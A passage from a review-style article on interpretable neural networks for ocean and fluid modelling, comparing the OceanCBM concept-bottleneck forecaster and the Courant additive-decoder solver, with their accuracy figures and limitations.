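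Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no stable match between Walrus's features and familiar quantities. They warn that features that look interpretable may result from the way researchers probe a model, and they see no reliable way to tell whether an unfamiliar representation is a new insight or just an effective shortcut. They suggest starting from simpler, more interpretable designs and scaling these up. Their negative result is weak evidence about Walrus, but their warning about features that look interpretable doesn't depend on it.

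Sonnewald has also worked on such a design. Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald (2026), in *OceanCBM*, built a network that forecasts the heat in the ocean's upper mixed layer one month ahead in the North Atlantic. Its prediction has to pass through five maps, called concepts, which a final linear layer combines:

heat content = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ + w₅c₅ + b

Training pushes four of the maps towards known physical quantities: the heat exchanged with deeper water as the layer deepens, the change in current with depth, the water's resistance to vertical mixing, and the rate at which the layer's depth changes. The fifth is unconstrained, so the network can use it for anything the other four miss.

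This structure barely reduced accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual departures from the monthly average ranged from 0.912 to 0.921 across the four seasons, compared with 0.913 to 0.922 for a similar network without the required concepts. The concept values were less accurate. Their summer correlation was 0.77 for heat exchange and at most 0.81 for resistance to mixing. For the change in current with depth, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.67 across the seasons.

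Suri and colleagues trained the network five times from different random initial weights. The five versions predicted about equally well but weighted the concepts differently. Méloux and colleagues found a different problem, in which several explanations fit a single network. In Suri and colleagues' study, the networks themselves differ, so even a complete explanation of one would not show how the others work or how the ocean works.

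They report that the weights varied less than in networks without the free concept or without any required concepts. The comparison with networks that have no required concepts is not quite fair, because their internal maps have no fixed labels. Two copies of such a network could compute the same five things in a different order and appear inconsistent.

The free concept is also a potential loophole, because the network could send most of the forecast through it. Suri and colleagues reply that the free concept differs from the predicted heat content in an organised way, especially along the major currents. This shows that the two maps are not identical, but not how much the physical concepts contribute. The design makes it easy to test this directly by replacing one concept at a time with its monthly average and measuring how much the forecast worsens. Even if the physical concepts matter,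 only the last step is transparent, because an ordinary neural network still computes the concepts from the input.

Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Courant*, make a fluid solver's output easier to divide up. The network summarises the flow in a set of latent vectors, each of which starts from a chosen point in space. The decoder is simple enough for the predicted field to split exactly into a constant part and one contribution from each latent vector:

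û(x) = u₀ + δ₁(x) + δ₂(x) + … + δ_L(x)

For flow past a cylinder, most of the largest contributions covered compact, separate regions, although nothing in the training loss required this. One latent vector followed the vortices just behind the cylinder, another the vortices further downstream, and a third the thin layer of fluid at the cylinder's surface. The latent state oscillated at the frequency of the real vortex shedding and stayed within 20% of that frequency for about 300 seconds, although training covered only about 100 seconds.

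Courant was more interpretable, but its accuracy was mixed. Its normalised error for the cylinder was 0.17, against 0.13 for the best competing models. It did better than its competitors on a centrifugal pump (0.17 against 0.29), but its error for flow around an aerofoil was about seven times that of the best model.

Any network with a linear last layer can split its output into an exact sum, so the sum alone is not an explanation. In Courant, the parts are also mostly local. But the latent vectors exchange information before decoding, so a contribution that appears only behind the cylinder may depend on the flow anywhere. The split shows where each latent vector affects the output but not what caused its value. Kumar and colleagues describe their evidence on interpretability as mainly qualitative and visual.

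Both designs have parts that researchers can test directly, without first training an autoencoder to find them. So far, both have been used on much narrower tasks than GraphCast's. OceanCBM predicts one quantity in one ocean from monthly averages, and Courant's results on changing flow come mainly from a single cylinder wake. It is not yet known whether either approach can keep its accuracy in a global weather model, where researchers would have to decide in advance which concepts to require.
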